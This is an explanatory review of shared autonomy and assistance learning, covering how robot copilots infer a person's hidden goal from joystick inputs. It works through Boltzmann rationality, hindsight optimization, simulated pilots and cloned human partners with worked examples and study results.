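# Modelling diverse human goals and skills in shared autonomy and assistance learning

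## What a helper must guess about the person it helps

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control one system together, and the machine helps toward a goal that only the person knows. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) gives "shared control" as the traditional name and reviews uses ranging from brain-controlled cursors to robots for stroke rehabilitation. Other researchers apply it to flying drones and assembling machine parts remotely.

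In a simple case, a person uses a joystick to move a robot arm toward one of two cups on a table, one on the left and one on the right. Steering a gripper this way is slow and fiddly, so a program monitors the joystick and the scene and adds its own motions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called the person the pilot and the program the copilot, and other researchers have kept the names. Assistance learning means training a machine to help someone whose goal it cannot observe. The term also covers machines that work beside a person instead of through the same controls, such as a program that lays blocks for a house that somebody else has in mind.

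The pilot pushes the stick to the left. She may want the left cup, or she may want the right cup and her thumb slipped. She may also want the right cup but always swing the arm left first, because she likes to see the handle before she closes in. The copilot receives the same push in all three cases but should help differently in each.

People differ in their goals, skill and habits. A goal is what a person is trying to bring about, such as getting the tea on the left or the water on the right. Skill is how well their actions serve that goal. Someone who has used the robot arm for months steers straight to the target, while a newcomer overshoots and backs up. A habit is a consistent way of acting that neither goal nor skill determines. Of two equally skilled users, one may lift the arm and then move it across, and the other may move it across first.

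### The guessing problem in symbols

The state *s* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where the arm is, where the cups stand, and whether the gripper is open. The pilot's action *a* is a push of the stick, and the copilot's action *m* is a motion of its own. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a, m) gives the probability that the next state is s′. The reward for each step, R(s, a, m; θ), depends on the goal θ. Closing the gripper on the left cup earns a point if θ is the left cup and nothing if θ is the right one.

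A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human policy π(a | s, θ) gives the probability of each push in each situation for a person with goal θ, and these probabilities reflect the person's skill and habits. With the arm midway between the cups, a steady pilot who wants the right cup might push right with probability 0.9 and a shaky one with probability 0.6. In this form the policy is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the present scene and the goal. The copilot needs memory because it does not observe θ, and earlier pushes are evidence about it. Its policy σ(m | h) therefore depends on *h*, the whole history of states and actions so far.

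The copilot's belief b(θ) is its current probability for each goal θ. After a push *a* in state *s*, the copilot uses Bayes' rule to update this belief. It multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely that push was under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one, so b′(θ) ∝ π(a | s, θ) b(θ).

Two standard models tie these pieces together. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes one decision-maker who acts step by step while part of the state stays hidden and each observation gives some evidence about the hidden part. An assistance game has two players, the person and the machine, who receive the same reward. A random draw from a prior P₀(s, θ) sets the opening scene and the goal, and only the person sees the goal. Together the two policies earn

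J(π, σ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ; θ) ],

the expected sum of rewards, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define a best response to a given human policy as an assistant policy that makes J as large as possible.

Finding that best response is a two-player problem only while π is free to change. Once the designer fixes π, the person becomes part of the environment, like gravity or the friction of the gripper. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ). The copilot picks *m*, the person's push comes out of the table π(a | s, θ), and the scene moves. The probability that the copilot observes push *a* and new scene s′ is

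π(a | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a, m),

and the expected reward for choosing *m* is

Σₐ π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a, m; θ),

while θ stays as it was. These are the transitions, observations and rewards of a single decision-maker with a partly hidden state, so the game has turned into a POMDP. (If the copilot sees the push before it moves, as it usually does with a joystick, the push joins the visible part of the state.) Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit the equivalence to work by Shah and colleagues from 2020, call the result an assistance POMDP.

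Both formulas depend on the human policy π, so a designer who gets the physics and the reward exactly right can still train the copilot to help in the wrong way if π describes somebody else. Suppose the copilot starts with even odds on the two cups and the pilot pushes left. If the human model assumes that people push toward their cup nine times in ten, the belief in the left cup rises to 0.9. If it assumes an unsteady person who does so only six times in ten, the belief rises to 0.6. If it assumes people who like to swing out to the left, and who push left with probability 0.8 when they want the right cup and 0.6 when they want the left one, the belief in the left cup falls to 0.43, so the push is weak evidence for the right cup. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call it a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in belief depends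 on the entire human policy as well as on the observed action.

The hidden state can include more than the person's goal. If ψ stands for whatever determines a person's skill and habits, the human policy becomes π(a | s, θ, ψ) and the hidden state becomes (s, θ, ψ). *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies a version of this to a machine that gives advice, with one set of hidden parameters for what the person wants and another for the person's biases. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant's belief covers a person's limits and current state of mind, and the assistant decides which past observation to remind the person of. The hidden state can also include whatever the person remembers. Adding these variables makes the belief larger. A belief over two cups is one number, while a belief over everything a person may have remembered or forgotten grows with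 every step.

### Where the models came from

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues first described assistance in these terms in 2007, as an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. Their longer account, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), calls it a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person's policy, π, is part of the model's definition, along with the states and rewards, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". The designer therefore doesn't have to assume that people are competent, but must still work out what the policy is. Fern and colleagues learn it by watching the person, starting from a prior that favours policies closer to optimal.

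They also proved that finding the best help is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every physical action is certain, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. The proof relies on an unusual kind of person, whose actions give almost no evidence about the goal until the episode ends. Someone reaching for a cup reveals the goal much sooner, so the theorem is less discouraging for joystick control than it sounds.

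Roboticists approached the problem as one of control. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) described assistance as a blend of two policies. The robot executes (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the pilot's input, P is the robot's prediction of where the pilot wants it to be, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the prediction counts. The robot must therefore predict the goal and then decide how far to trust its prediction. The experiment in their earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), was close to the case of the two cups. Eight people steered an arm toward one of two objects on a table, and their goal was always the farther one, so a robot that assumed the nearer object was the goal would start out wrong. From their user research, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that no single setting of α suits every case, because the right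 one varies with how sure the robot is of its prediction, how far it trusts the pilot, and who the pilot is. The formula does not specify how a robot would learn the differences between pilots.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a player who shares the robot's reward. This gives the person a reason to teach the robot, which is missing from the hidden-goal model because it treats the person as part of the environment. The paper illustrates this with an example in which a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. The goal θ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

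Suppose a person has θ = 0.52, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone will infer from the two paperclips that θ is 0.75 on average, and it will make 90 more, worth 46.8 to this person. If both understand that making one of each means the person has almost no preference, the person can do that and the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

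Solving for both policies at once also leads to a POMDP, but this is a separate result from the one above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an imaginary coordinator could plan for the pair. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the person that assigns an action to each goal the person might have. With five joystick moves and two cups, there are 25 such rules. This game-theoretic approach also relies on a demanding model of the person. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the resulting robot policy is optimal only if the person always picks the optimal action.

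### Simulated pilots

Researchers need a source for a fixed π, and it must also be able to act if they use it for training. Copilots usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but this takes far more trials than a person will sit through. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, call training with people in the loop costly and hard to scale. Researchers therefore let the copilot practise with a simulated pilot (some papers say "surrogate"), a program that issues the joystick commands in the person's place.

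Reddy and colleagues built simulated pilots for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot cannot see the flags. The researchers first trained a good pilot that knew the landing site, then made two impaired versions of it. The laggy pilot repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at every step, so it chooses a new action only about once in seven steps, like a person with slow reactions. The noisy pilot takes a random action with probability 0.3, like a person who hits the wrong key. They also wrote a "sensor" pilot, which fires the side thruster that pushes the craft toward the site without accounting for gravity, so its actions show the copilot where to go but the copilot has to do the flying.

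Flying alone, the laggy pilot and the noisy pilot each landed successfully in 15% of episodes, against 72% for the unspoiled pilot. They have the same skill by that measure, but the laggy pilot produces long runs of stale commands, while the noisy pilot produces scattered wrong ones. A single number for skill therefore leaves out information that a copilot needs. The laggy pilot also slightly violates the memoryless assumption, because what it does now depends on what it did a moment ago.

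The choice of simulated pilot used in training can matter a lot or very little, depending on which pilot the copilot later helps. Reddy and colleagues trained copilots with different simulated pilots and tested each pairing of copilot and pilot over 100 episodes. With the sensor pilot flying, the copilot trained with it landed 46% of the time, compared with 10% for the copilot trained with the noisy pilot and 0% for the one trained with the laggy pilot. With the laggy pilot flying, success ranged only from 29% to 38% across all the copilots, including one trained with no pilot, which scored 29%. Differences that small can easily arise by chance in 100 episodes. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the laggy and noisy pilots are both degraded versions of the same good pilot, whereas the sensor pilot signals its goal in its own way.

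Simulating a person by degrading an expert's actions also misses how real people behave. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) used laggy and noisy pilots, but added an imitation pilot trained by behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to predict recorded human actions from the situations in which people took them. An imitation pilot can pick up habits that nobody thought to program, but it is limited by what the recordings cover. Sha and colleagues describe cloned pilots as brittle when data are scarce, because a copilot's interventions steer the system into situations that the recordings do not contain. Their own simulated pilot finds the nearest matches in less than five minutes of recorded steering and replays short stretches of them with small random disturbances, so that its commands stay close to ones a person gave.

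### Four ways to fill in the human policy

Researchers differ on what to use for the human policy π when users vary. Some assume that everyone chooses actions by the same rule, usually one that favours better actions over worse ones, and infer only the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues favour learning one human policy from recorded behaviour and training the assistant against it, as they did in a block-building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Other researchers would train the assistant against a distribution of human policies, so that it practises with pilots of varying skill and habits before it helps a real one. Schaff and Walter would have the copilot make the smallest corrections that satisfy constraints common to every task, such as not crashing. They do not model what the person wants or how the person chooses actions, although they do train the copilot with simulated pilots.

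These views differ on several points. It is unclear whether a distribution of memoryless policies can express anything that one policy with memory cannot, or whether a copilot can use the first few pushes of a joystick to tell a shaky pilot who wants the right cup from a steady one who wants the left. Researchers also disagree on whether simulated pilots should be many and varied or few and realistic, and on whether novices and experts need different kinds of help or just different amounts. Using a fixed π also means assuming that people will keep acting as they did before the copilot arrived. A pilot who learns that the arm will correct her mistakes may stop steering carefully, and the copilot's training would then no longer match her behaviour.

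## Guessing the goal while assuming everyone acts alike

A person's goal changes far more often than the way they steer. Someone making breakfast with a robot arm may reach for a cup, a spoon and a box of cereal within a few minutes, moving the joystick with the same unsteady thumb each time. Researchers who infer only the goal therefore design the copilot to estimate what they expect to vary most. They assume everyone chooses actions by the same rule and treat whatever it fails to explain as noise.

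A copilot that uses the same rule for everybody needs no recordings of the individual, so it can help a new user from the first reach. It can also start helping before it has settled on a goal, because the rule turns each push into evidence about every goal, and some motions serve several goals at once. For example, if both cups stand at the far end of the table, moving forward helps the user reach either one.

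The rule can tell goals apart even if it describes each person's behaviour only roughly. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, fitted one rule, with a single setting for how reliable people are, to 1,968 recorded cursor movements toward targets. On 194 held-out movements, the rule picked the right target 74.6% of the time when the cursor had covered a quarter of its path, 91.2% at the halfway point and 98.7% at three quarters. Accuracy will probably be lower for a robot arm, because the goal of a gripper that must also turn and close is harder to infer than that of a cursor on a flat screen.

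### Boltzmann rationality

The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions exponentially more often. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the total reward that a person with goal θ can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and then carrying on sensibly. The human policy is

π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions available and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliable the person is. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) puts it, varying β from zero to infinity takes the model from completely random choice to choice that is always optimal. In between, cheap mistakes are common and expensive ones are rare. If one push is worth 1 more than another, the person chooses it about 2.7 times as often when β is 1, and about 20 times as often when β is 3.

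*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula from how little a designer may know. Suppose the designer knows only that a person's choices are good enough, in the sense that their average reward reaches some level c. Many sets of probabilities would satisfy that. The one that builds in the least extra information is the one with the highest entropy, −Σ pₐ log pₐ, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. To find it, the designer maximises the entropy while requiring that Σ pₐ = 1 and Σ pₐQₐ = c. Giving these two constraints the multipliers λ and β, and setting the derivative for each pₐ to zero, yields

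−log pₐ − 1 + βQₐ + λ = 0.

So pₐ equals exp(βQₐ) times a factor that is the same for every action, which is the Boltzmann formula. β takes the value that makes the average reward equal c, so a more skilled person, with a higher c, gets a higher β. This derivation makes the formula a sensible default when the designer knows nothing else about the person, but it gives no reason to keep the formula once the designer learns, say, that the person always swings the arm left first.

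*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same formula from conditions on choice. Given standard assumptions about how a person values uncertain prospects, and at least three actions to choose from, a policy is Boltzmann if and only if it meets two further conditions: monotonicity, which roughly means that better actions are more likely, and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two actions do not depend on what else is available. With only two actions, any increasing function of the difference in value meets these conditions, so the designer of a joystick that goes only left or right can choose a different function.

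Independence is the easier condition to doubt. If pushing left and pushing right are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 1/2. If the designer then splits "left" into two almost identical pushes, one tilted very slightly upward, the formula gives all three pushes a probability of 1/3. The model now predicts that the pilot will go left two times in three, although nothing about her has changed. Independence also makes the rule memoryless, so it misses systematic habits, as *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out.

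### From a push to a decision

The left cup is A, the right cup is B, and the pilot can push the joystick toward either one. If she wants A, pushing toward A is worth 1.39 more than pushing toward B. If she wants B, pushing toward B is worth 0.85 more than pushing toward A, perhaps because B is farther away and leaves more room to correct a detour. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a push toward A a probability of 0.8 when the goal is A and 0.3 when it is B.

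The copilot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each cup, and the pilot pushes toward A. Bayes' rule gives

b(A) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.727.

A second push toward A raises the belief to 0.877 and a third to 0.950. Each push multiplies the odds on A by 0.8/0.3, or 8/3.

The copilot must still choose a motion. Heading for A has a cost of 4 if A is the goal and 10 if it is not, because the arm then has to back out and cross the table. A middle path between the cups has a cost of 5 either way. If *b* is the copilot's belief that A is the goal, heading for A has an expected cost of 4*b* + 10(1 − *b*), or 10 − 6*b*. This is below 5 only when *b* is above 5/6, or about 0.833.

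| Pushes toward A | Belief in A | Expected cost of heading for A | Cost of the middle path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 7.00 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 5.64 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.877 | 4.74 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 4.30 | 5 |

The arm should take the middle path after the first push and commit to cup A after the second. If it always went for the more likely cup, it would commit after the first push, which is too early.

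How many pushes the arm should wait for depends on β. If the pilot's true β is half what the copilot assumes, a push toward A has probability 0.67 when she wants A and 0.40 when she wants B. The correct probability that she wants A is then 0.628, 0.740, 0.827 and 0.890 after one, two, three and four pushes toward A, so the arm should wait for the fourth. A copilot with the wrong β still commits after the second, because it overestimates how strongly each push indicates her goal. When she wants B, her first two pushes will both go toward A 16% of the time, compared with 9% for a pilot with the assumed β.

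### Helping toward one goal or toward all of them

Dragan and Srinivasa's blending formula is one of the predict-then-blend methods, in which the copilot helps only toward the most likely goal and helps more as its confidence grows. After the first push in the example, such a copilot either starts toward A too soon or holds back and leaves the pilot to steer alone. It never considers the middle path, because that path is not the best route to either cup.

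Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed helping toward the whole set of goals at once. Solving the resulting POMDP exactly is out of reach for a robot arm with continuous motions, so they use an approximation. For each goal, the copilot works out what a motion *m* would cost in total if that goal were certain. It then averages these costs according to its belief,

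Q(b, m, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, m, a),

where *a* is the pilot's latest push, and moves in the direction that lowers the average. (Q here is a cost, so lower is better.) The cost table above is the same calculation with only two motions to compare. The name "hindsight optimization" reflects the pretence that the goal will become known right after the next motion.

Because the copilot plans as if it were about to learn the goal anyway, it never asks a question or moves in order to find out the goal. Javdani and colleagues still think this suits a joystick, because the pilot constantly supplies new information without being asked, and they expect that repeated questions would annoy her.

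Javdani and colleagues use a human model to update the belief about the pilot's goal. They assume that a sequence of pushes becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, which is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole sequences, with costs in place of rewards. They update the belief only from the pilot's pushes, not from where the arm ends up. Otherwise the copilot's own motion toward A would count as evidence for A, which would increase the help toward A and produce still more evidence for it. When they calculate the cost of finishing the task, they assume that the pilot lets go and the robot does the rest. A poor human model can therefore distort the belief, but not the estimate of how hard each goal is to reach. A further term penalises motions that differ from the pilot's command.

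Ten people tested the method. All had experience in robotics but were new to this system. Each person used two joysticks to move a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a glass on a table, picking up each object once with hindsight optimization and once with predict-then-blend. Both methods used the same predictor. Half the participants started with each method. People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021).

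Participants leaned towards blending over hindsight optimization on both questions about preference, though neither result was statistically significant with ten people. When asked whether they would like to use each system, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. When asked which they preferred, they averaged 2.9, where 1 meant blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant hindsight optimization. Javdani and colleagues had expected the opposite because earlier studies found that people like systems that finish sooner. The participants did notice the speed, and one said that it became a little faster with practice but "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own."

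The recordings of their movements suggest why opinions split. Some who preferred hindsight optimization let the arm move mostly on its own and made only small corrections. One never pushed along one of the three axes because the arm always moved that way unprompted. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm, as if it were following a route they would not have chosen. Javdani and colleagues concluded that the robot should learn a separate cost function for each user, which partly drops the assumption that everyone acts alike.

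The speed advantage is also hard to attribute to averaging over goals. The blending system measured its confidence by the distance to the nearest target and gave no help beyond a certain distance, while hindsight optimization helped from the starting position. An arm that helps for longer may well finish sooner regardless of how it chooses its direction, and it may also seem less under the user's control. A blending system that based its confidence on the belief about the user's goal would have been a closer comparison.

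### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Both methods need a list of goals before the pilot touches the joystick. The list is short for three objects on a table, but a kitchen has many more possible goals, and they change as the person works. For example, somebody who has just opened the oven probably wants to put food in it. If the true goal is missing from the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, so the copilot can assign a very high probability to a wrong one.

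Pretrained models that handle images and language can write the list of possible goals on the spot. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses one such model to propose pairs of a skill and an object from an image of the scene, such as pouring into the pan. A second model chooses among the proposals using recent images of the pilot's steering. The system runs the second model several times in parallel, and if enough of the answers agree, it tells the pilot aloud what it plans to do. If she confirms with a key press, it takes over and performs the whole step. If too few answers agree, it stays silent and she keeps steering.

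Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper to steer a mobile robot with arms through three household tasks. They succeeded in about 89% of attempts, compared with 76% when steering without help. Two older forms of assistance did much worse than no help. The one that guessed the object from its distance to the gripper reached 40%, and the one that updated a Bayesian belief reached 45%, even though both used Casper's guess about which skill the person wanted. A wrong guess slows people down because they have to notice it and undo it.

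Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on recorded segments of steering, including a version of the Bayesian method with a Boltzmann model of the joystick inputs. On average, this version did about as well as the one that used distance alone, and Casper did better than both. In one recording, the pilot was carrying pasta, and the older methods predicted that it was meant for a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan. They lacked the knowledge that people pour pasta into pans, which belongs in a Bayesian method's prior over goals, so a more accurate β would not have fixed the error.

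Casper relies on whatever its pretrained model has learned about how a moving gripper relates to a person's purpose, rather than on a written rule for how people act. It applies this to everyone, so it still assumes that people act alike, but nobody can inspect or adjust that assumption. Casper also represents a goal only as a skill and an object, so its guesses can't capture a pilot's wish to move a cup slowly or by a particular route.

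Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, brought back the explicit belief while keeping the open list. They use a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses, called particles. Here each particle is a possible goal. A language model reads a written description of the scene and the goals already completed or rejected, and proposes new goals many times in parallel. The system merges proposals that mean the same thing and keeps counting until it estimates that the next proposal has at least a 95% chance of repeating an earlier one. It estimates this chance as 1 minus the share of proposals that have come up only once, so it would stop with two such proposals among forty. It drops the proposals that appeared once and gives the rest starting weights proportional to how often they came up.

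The pilot's inputs then change the weights. For each goal, the system works out how it would move the arm itself, a_R, and compares that with the pilot's command, a_H, averaged over one second:

P(a_H | s, θ) ∝ exp[β (cos(a_H, a_R) + 1)].

The cosine is 1 when the push and the motion for a goal point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. With β = 1, a push that matches the motion for one goal and is at right angles to the motion for another multiplies the odds of the first goal over the second by about 2.7, almost the same factor as a push in the two-cup example.

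The system starts helping when one goal's weight passes 0.8. Even then, the robot's motion gets a weight of only 0.1 in the blend, so the pilot can always override it. If her command points away from the motion for every goal on the list, the system gives no help, and the language model uses the mismatch in making its next proposals. This partly repairs the fault in Bayes' rule described above, because the system can now reject all of its guesses.

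Twelve people tried the particle filter, plain joystick control, Casper, and a system called SAPS. SAPS steers with a pretrained robot policy and had the advantage of being given the goal in speech. In two scenes for which the robots had suitable skills or training, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with the particle filter than with Casper or SAPS. They succeeded about as often and as quickly as with plain joystick control, but spent less of the time steering. Eleven of the twelve liked the particle filter best. Some complained that Casper kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

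Fu and colleagues ran Casper on a different language model from the one its designers used, which may partly explain its poor performance. In a third scene, for which no robot had been prepared, SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. The particle filter reached 100%, but only on the third repetition, after it had learned from the pilot's corrections and the pilot had also had practice.

The human model in this system is simpler than the one Javdani and colleagues used. It assumes that people push in the direction the robot would have chosen, with errors equally likely on either side and the same β for everyone. If a pilot swings wide to the left before moving towards the cup on the right, her input counts as evidence against her own goal while she is swinging left. The low blending weight limits the harm from wrong guesses about the goal, but it also limits how much the copilot can help someone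 who can barely steer.

A system that proposes goals as the person works can also ask about them. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that also keeps a belief over an open set of goals, and asks a clarifying question when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. Hindsight optimization does not deliberately gather information in this way.

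### Training the belief and the assistance together

In all these systems, the copilot forms its belief first and then decides how to help. Farhadi and colleagues argue that this order wastes information, because a belief can be accurate on average and still be wrong when it matters most, such as in a narrow gap between obstacles. Their system, BRACE, starts from a Bayesian belief in which a push becomes exponentially less likely the more it differs from the best one in angle and size, with β = 10 for everyone. At that setting, a push that points ten degrees farther from one target than from another cuts the odds on the first by a factor of about 3.4, before the system smooths its estimates over time.

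A neural network uses the scene, the nearby obstacles and the belief in each goal to set γ, the machine's share of control (α in the blending formula). It trains by reinforcement learning on simulated pilots. The reward also adjusts the inference step, so the belief shifts toward values that make the help more effective.

According to the first of the design's two theorems, the best γ falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles become more of a constraint. The theorem's listed conditions are that the benefit of help is a smooth function of γ with a single peak, that belief about the goal can vary smoothly from spread out to concentrated, and that help is worth more when constraints are tighter. The last condition nearly assumes the result about obstacles. The result about uncertainty needs another condition, which Farhadi and colleagues add in the appendix and call expert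 efficiency. It requires that a little more help does more good for the true goal than for the average goal.

That condition can fail in the paper's own opening example, where a person wants either a large water glass or a small pill bottle. If the best γ is 0.2 for the glass, which is easy to grasp, and 0.8 for the bottle, and the benefit falls with the square of the distance from the best value, then the best compromise at even odds is 0.5. If the person then steers clearly toward the glass, uncertainty falls and the best γ falls to 0.2, the reverse of what the theorem states. The proof also pairs each possible goal with the expert action for that goal, so it leaves out the harm of steering toward the wrong object, which is the main reason to hold back when unsure.

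The second theorem concerns the advantage of using the whole belief over choosing the best γ for the likeliest goal. If the belief is correct, using all of it cannot do worse on average, because the copilot picks the γ with the highest expected benefit. That much holds for benefits of any shape. The size of the advantage is where the theorem goes wrong. The main text gives the formula

½ E[ |U″| (γ*_θ − γ*)² ],

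where U″ is the curvature of the benefit, γ*_θ is the best setting for goal θ and γ* is the best setting given the belief. This measures how far the copilot falls short of one that knows the goal, and not its lead over a copilot that acts on its best guess.

With a belief of 0.7 that the goal is the glass and 0.3 that it is the bottle, using the whole belief gives γ = 0.38, while using only the best guess gives γ = 0.2. The first falls short of perfect knowledge by 0.076 and the second by 0.108, so the true advantage of using the whole belief is 0.032. The formula in the main text puts this advantage at 0.076, and a different approximation in the appendix puts it at 0.108, which is the entire shortfall of the best guess. The qualitative point still holds, since the advantage does grow when different goals require very different amounts of help.

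Both theorems assume a fixed belief, so neither shows that training the belief and the assistance together is better than training them one after the other. The evidence for joint training comes from an experiment by Farhadi and colleagues. Training only the assistance, with the pretrained belief frozen, gave a success rate of 81.5%. Joint training reached 90.7% from scratch and 94.9% when it started from a pretrained belief. They don't report how much these figures vary across training runs, but the 13-point gap between the lowest and highest is large.

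In a POMDP, a correct belief already contains everything from the past that is relevant to choosing an action, so a fully trained copilot could gain nothing by distorting it. If adjusting the belief helps this much, either the original rule for how people act was wrong in ways that mattered, or the network that set γ had not learned to make full use of a correct belief. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

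In a user study, twelve people moved a cursor to targets among obstacles under five conditions, for a total of 4,320 trials. They succeeded 98.3% of the time with BRACE, 92.5% with a copilot that steps in only when it estimates that its own action is better than the person's, 86.8% when they set γ themselves, and 72.1% without help. BRACE's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Users also rated BRACE highly, unlike the participants in the hindsight optimization study. The display may explain some of this difference, because BRACE's screen highlighted the inferred goal and showed how much help it was giving, whereas Javdani and colleagues told their participants nothing about how either method worked.

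Farhadi and colleagues report that BRACE helped people at every level of skill, including the weakest quarter (three of the twelve participants), who improved by 12.3%. They based the simulated pilot used in training on 798 cursor movements that 23 people, from novices to experts, made using brain signals. It combined a smooth path to the target with random drift. Joint training can therefore correct the original rule only toward that simulated pilot's behaviour, and it makes the same correction for every user. Farhadi and colleagues leave learning each individual's patterns, especially those of people with different motor impairments, to future work.

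## Training against one human policy learned from data

Some researchers clone a human policy from recordings and train the assistant with the clone. They use no rule for how people act, whereas BRACE corrects one.

Rational models describe real people poorly because people hesitate, take detours and undo their own work. Recordings contain these patterns, and a small number of recordings may be enough to learn a policy that beats a rational model. Fixing the human policy also reduces the game to a POMDP, which makes training feasible.

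If the human policy isn't fixed, each policy can depend on the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that a person can work out what the assistant believes, and has a reason to care, because that belief guides what the assistant does next. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs who play such a game many times and learn as they go. They found efficient algorithms that, in the long run, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, and proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Fixing the human policy lets a designer use the standard tools of reinforcement learning, but the problem is still hard in the worst case, as the PSPACE result of Fern and colleagues shows.

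### Cooking with a cloned partner

By 2019, programs that practised against copies of themselves had done well against human experts in Go and several video games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that competition had hidden a weakness in this method. An opponent's mistake leaves the program better off than it planned for, but a partner's mistake hurts them both. In their example, a program chooses a move that would earn the pair 8 points with a perfect partner, but they get only 1 because the person makes the wrong move.

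Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it on a dish to the serving counter. For each of five kitchens, the researchers kept 12 to 17 recordings of two people playing together. They cloned one human model from half of the recordings, for training, and a second from the other half, to stand in for real people during tests.

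Behaviour cloning treats choosing an action as a classification problem. The model took 64 features of the scene, such as the position of the nearest onion, and output a probability for each of six actions. Training raised the probability of the action the person had taken. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

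A new program then learned by reinforcement learning to cook with the clone, which it treated as part of the kitchen. In simulation, this program did much better with the stand-in than programs that had trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other programs. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of partner. The partner trained with the clone scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some kitchens a person paired with it outscored a pair of people.

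The programs trained by self-play behaved rigidly. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept colliding with people who didn't. The program trained with the clone used both pots and could give way.

The clone helped less where it was a poor copy, which Carroll and colleagues suggest is why two kitchens showed no gain. A separate test went worse. It used a planning program that chose its moves on the assumption that the clone was exactly right, and the planner got stuck in loops when paired with the stand-in, which was learned from the other half of the same data. So an assistant can exploit details of a human model that aren't true of another person, even when the two models are closely related.

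Overcooked tests only part of the problem, because both cooks know they share the goal of delivering soup. The program learned about players' skill and habits from the recordings, but it didn't have to guess their goal.

### A house that only one player can see

Laidlaw and colleagues added the hidden goal in their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, where a person and an assistant build a house out of blocks. The person sees the plan as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. At every step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. A correct placement or removal earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns −1, whichever player makes it.

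The house plans come from houses people built in an earlier study, so they have floors, walls and roofs in sensible places. An assistant can dig a foundation while knowing little about the plan, but it has to know a lot to add the decorations. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants only on houses they had kept out of training.

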